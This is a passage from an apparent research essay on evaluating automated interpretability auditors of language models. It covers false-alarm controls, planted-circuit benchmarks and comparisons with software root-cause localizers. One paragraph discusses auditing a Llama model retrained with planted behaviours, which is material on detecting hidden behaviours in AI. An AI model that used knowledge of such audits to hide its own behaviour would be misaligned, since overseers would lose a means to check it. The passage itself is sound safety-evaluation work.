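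Interchangeability can mislead in other ways, though these are inferences. Two heads that barely affect the output would look interchangeable even if they do different things. These could include backup heads, which matter only when another head is missing. Conversely, heads in distant layers might do the same job on differently encoded information, so swapping their weights would disrupt the model. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found. Planted circuits could help validate it, but the 84 that Khan and colleagues used average only 1.94 components each, so most are too small to contain several groups.

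### Cases with nothing to find

An auditor that always reports a mechanism would do well on a benchmark where every model has one. Software testing suggests a simple control. *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study by a diagnostic software vendor, runs the same application with and without a defect in its payment service, under the same traffic and monitoring. Without the defect, the correct answer is that there is no root cause.

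Similar controls for a circuit auditor could look like this:

| Control | Correct response | What a confident explanation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A model with no planted behaviour | Report that it found none | The auditor finds something in any model |
| A network with random weights | Report no learned mechanism | The explanation comes from the prompt or the auditor's own knowledge |
| A real graph with shuffled feature labels | Notice that the labels don't match the features' activity or effects | The auditor trusts labels without checking them |
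| An unassigned component in a planted circuit | Report that it doesn't affect the answer | The auditor mistakes activity for influence |

The third control gives features wrong labels, unlike the shuffled graph proposed earlier, which keeps the labels correct and changes the edges. For example, the Texas feature in the Dallas graph might be labeled "punctuation". An auditor that suppressed this feature and saw the model name another state's capital should question the label.

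Some existing results come close to these controls. Patel and colleagues put features into random groups and had a language model describe each group. When these descriptions were used to pick a group's feature out of ten, the choice was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 80.8% for groups that GPT-5 mini made from the top 50 features. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even a meaningless group can receive a description that beats guessing. Haklay and colleagues used random groups for the same purpose with their own measure. They also shuffled the experimental results and found that the agent's answers did depend on the evidence.

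Even an unmodified Llama has quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues left these in place, so an auditor could find a real problem and still get no credit for it. If retraining left traces, an auditor could also easily tell a retrained Llama from an untouched one. A fairer control would be a copy trained only on the ordinary conversations that the researchers mixed into their data. The auditor would then have to distinguish a planted behaviour from the side effects of training.

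Such controls need many runs. If an auditor correctly reported nothing in all 16 runs on one model, its true false-alarm rate on that model could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be far too high for screening thousands of graphs for a rare mechanism.

### Do planted cases predict performance on real ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted mechanisms are simpler and cleaner than natural ones. Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks are very small and that each runs only one algorithm. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find a circuit in these networks won't succeed in a leading language model. That seems reasonable in most cases, but a method could fail on planted networks because of small gradients and still work on natural ones.

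Passing the test is weaker evidence. HyVE running on Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on planted networks but badly on the natural Llama circuit, so auditors may rank differently on natural networks than on planted ones.

Software offers some evidence about moving from injected faults to live incidents. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a localizer at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with more than 200,000 microservices. The localizer follows failing requests to a few suspicious services, links their abnormal metrics with a general causal template, and uses language model agents to check those links. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it correctly identified both the service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 live incidents.

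This shows that a localizer can work well outside a test system, but the figure covers only "system-related" incidents, such as traffic surges, overloaded processors and slow databases. The engineers responsible for the affected services established the true causes afterwards, and they may already have seen KRCA's diagnosis. The average time to find a cause fell from about 52 minutes to 11.8, but the two averages come from different failures in different periods.

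The study also can't show how much performance drops between injected faults and real ones, because its separate test set of 300 cases consisted of real failures too. On that set, KRCA identified the right service 88% of the time and the right type of failure 79% of the time.

Two older localizers allow a rough comparison. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, lists their published results, and Fang and colleagues later ran both on their own harder set of injected faults.

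| Localizer | Published result | On the harder injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| MicroRCA | 89% precision on benchmark faults | Right service first in 37% of cases |
| MicroHECL | Right cause in the top three in 68% of cases at Alibaba | Right service in the top five in 34% of cases |

MicroRCA's score fell by more than half from one benchmark to another, while MicroHECL did better on a live system than on the injected faults. The survey warns against comparing test and production figures directly because the systems and measures differ. Even so, the results don't show that real faults are always harder to diagnose than injected ones. How faults spread and what the telemetry records may matter just as much. Pham's small set of production failures comes closest to a direct test, and BARO still outperformed CIRCA and RCD on it.

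Researchers can also use live failures to decide which difficulties to plant. Jiang and colleagues trace most of KRCA's errors to some important services lacking the metrics that the search needed, and to several failures sometimes spreading at once. For circuits, researchers could plant a mechanism that the transcoder reproduces poorly, or two mechanisms that affect the same answer. Testing whether an auditor can handle both, and whether it reports nothing when there is nothing to find, would be much more realistic than asking it to explain a clean circuit with two components.
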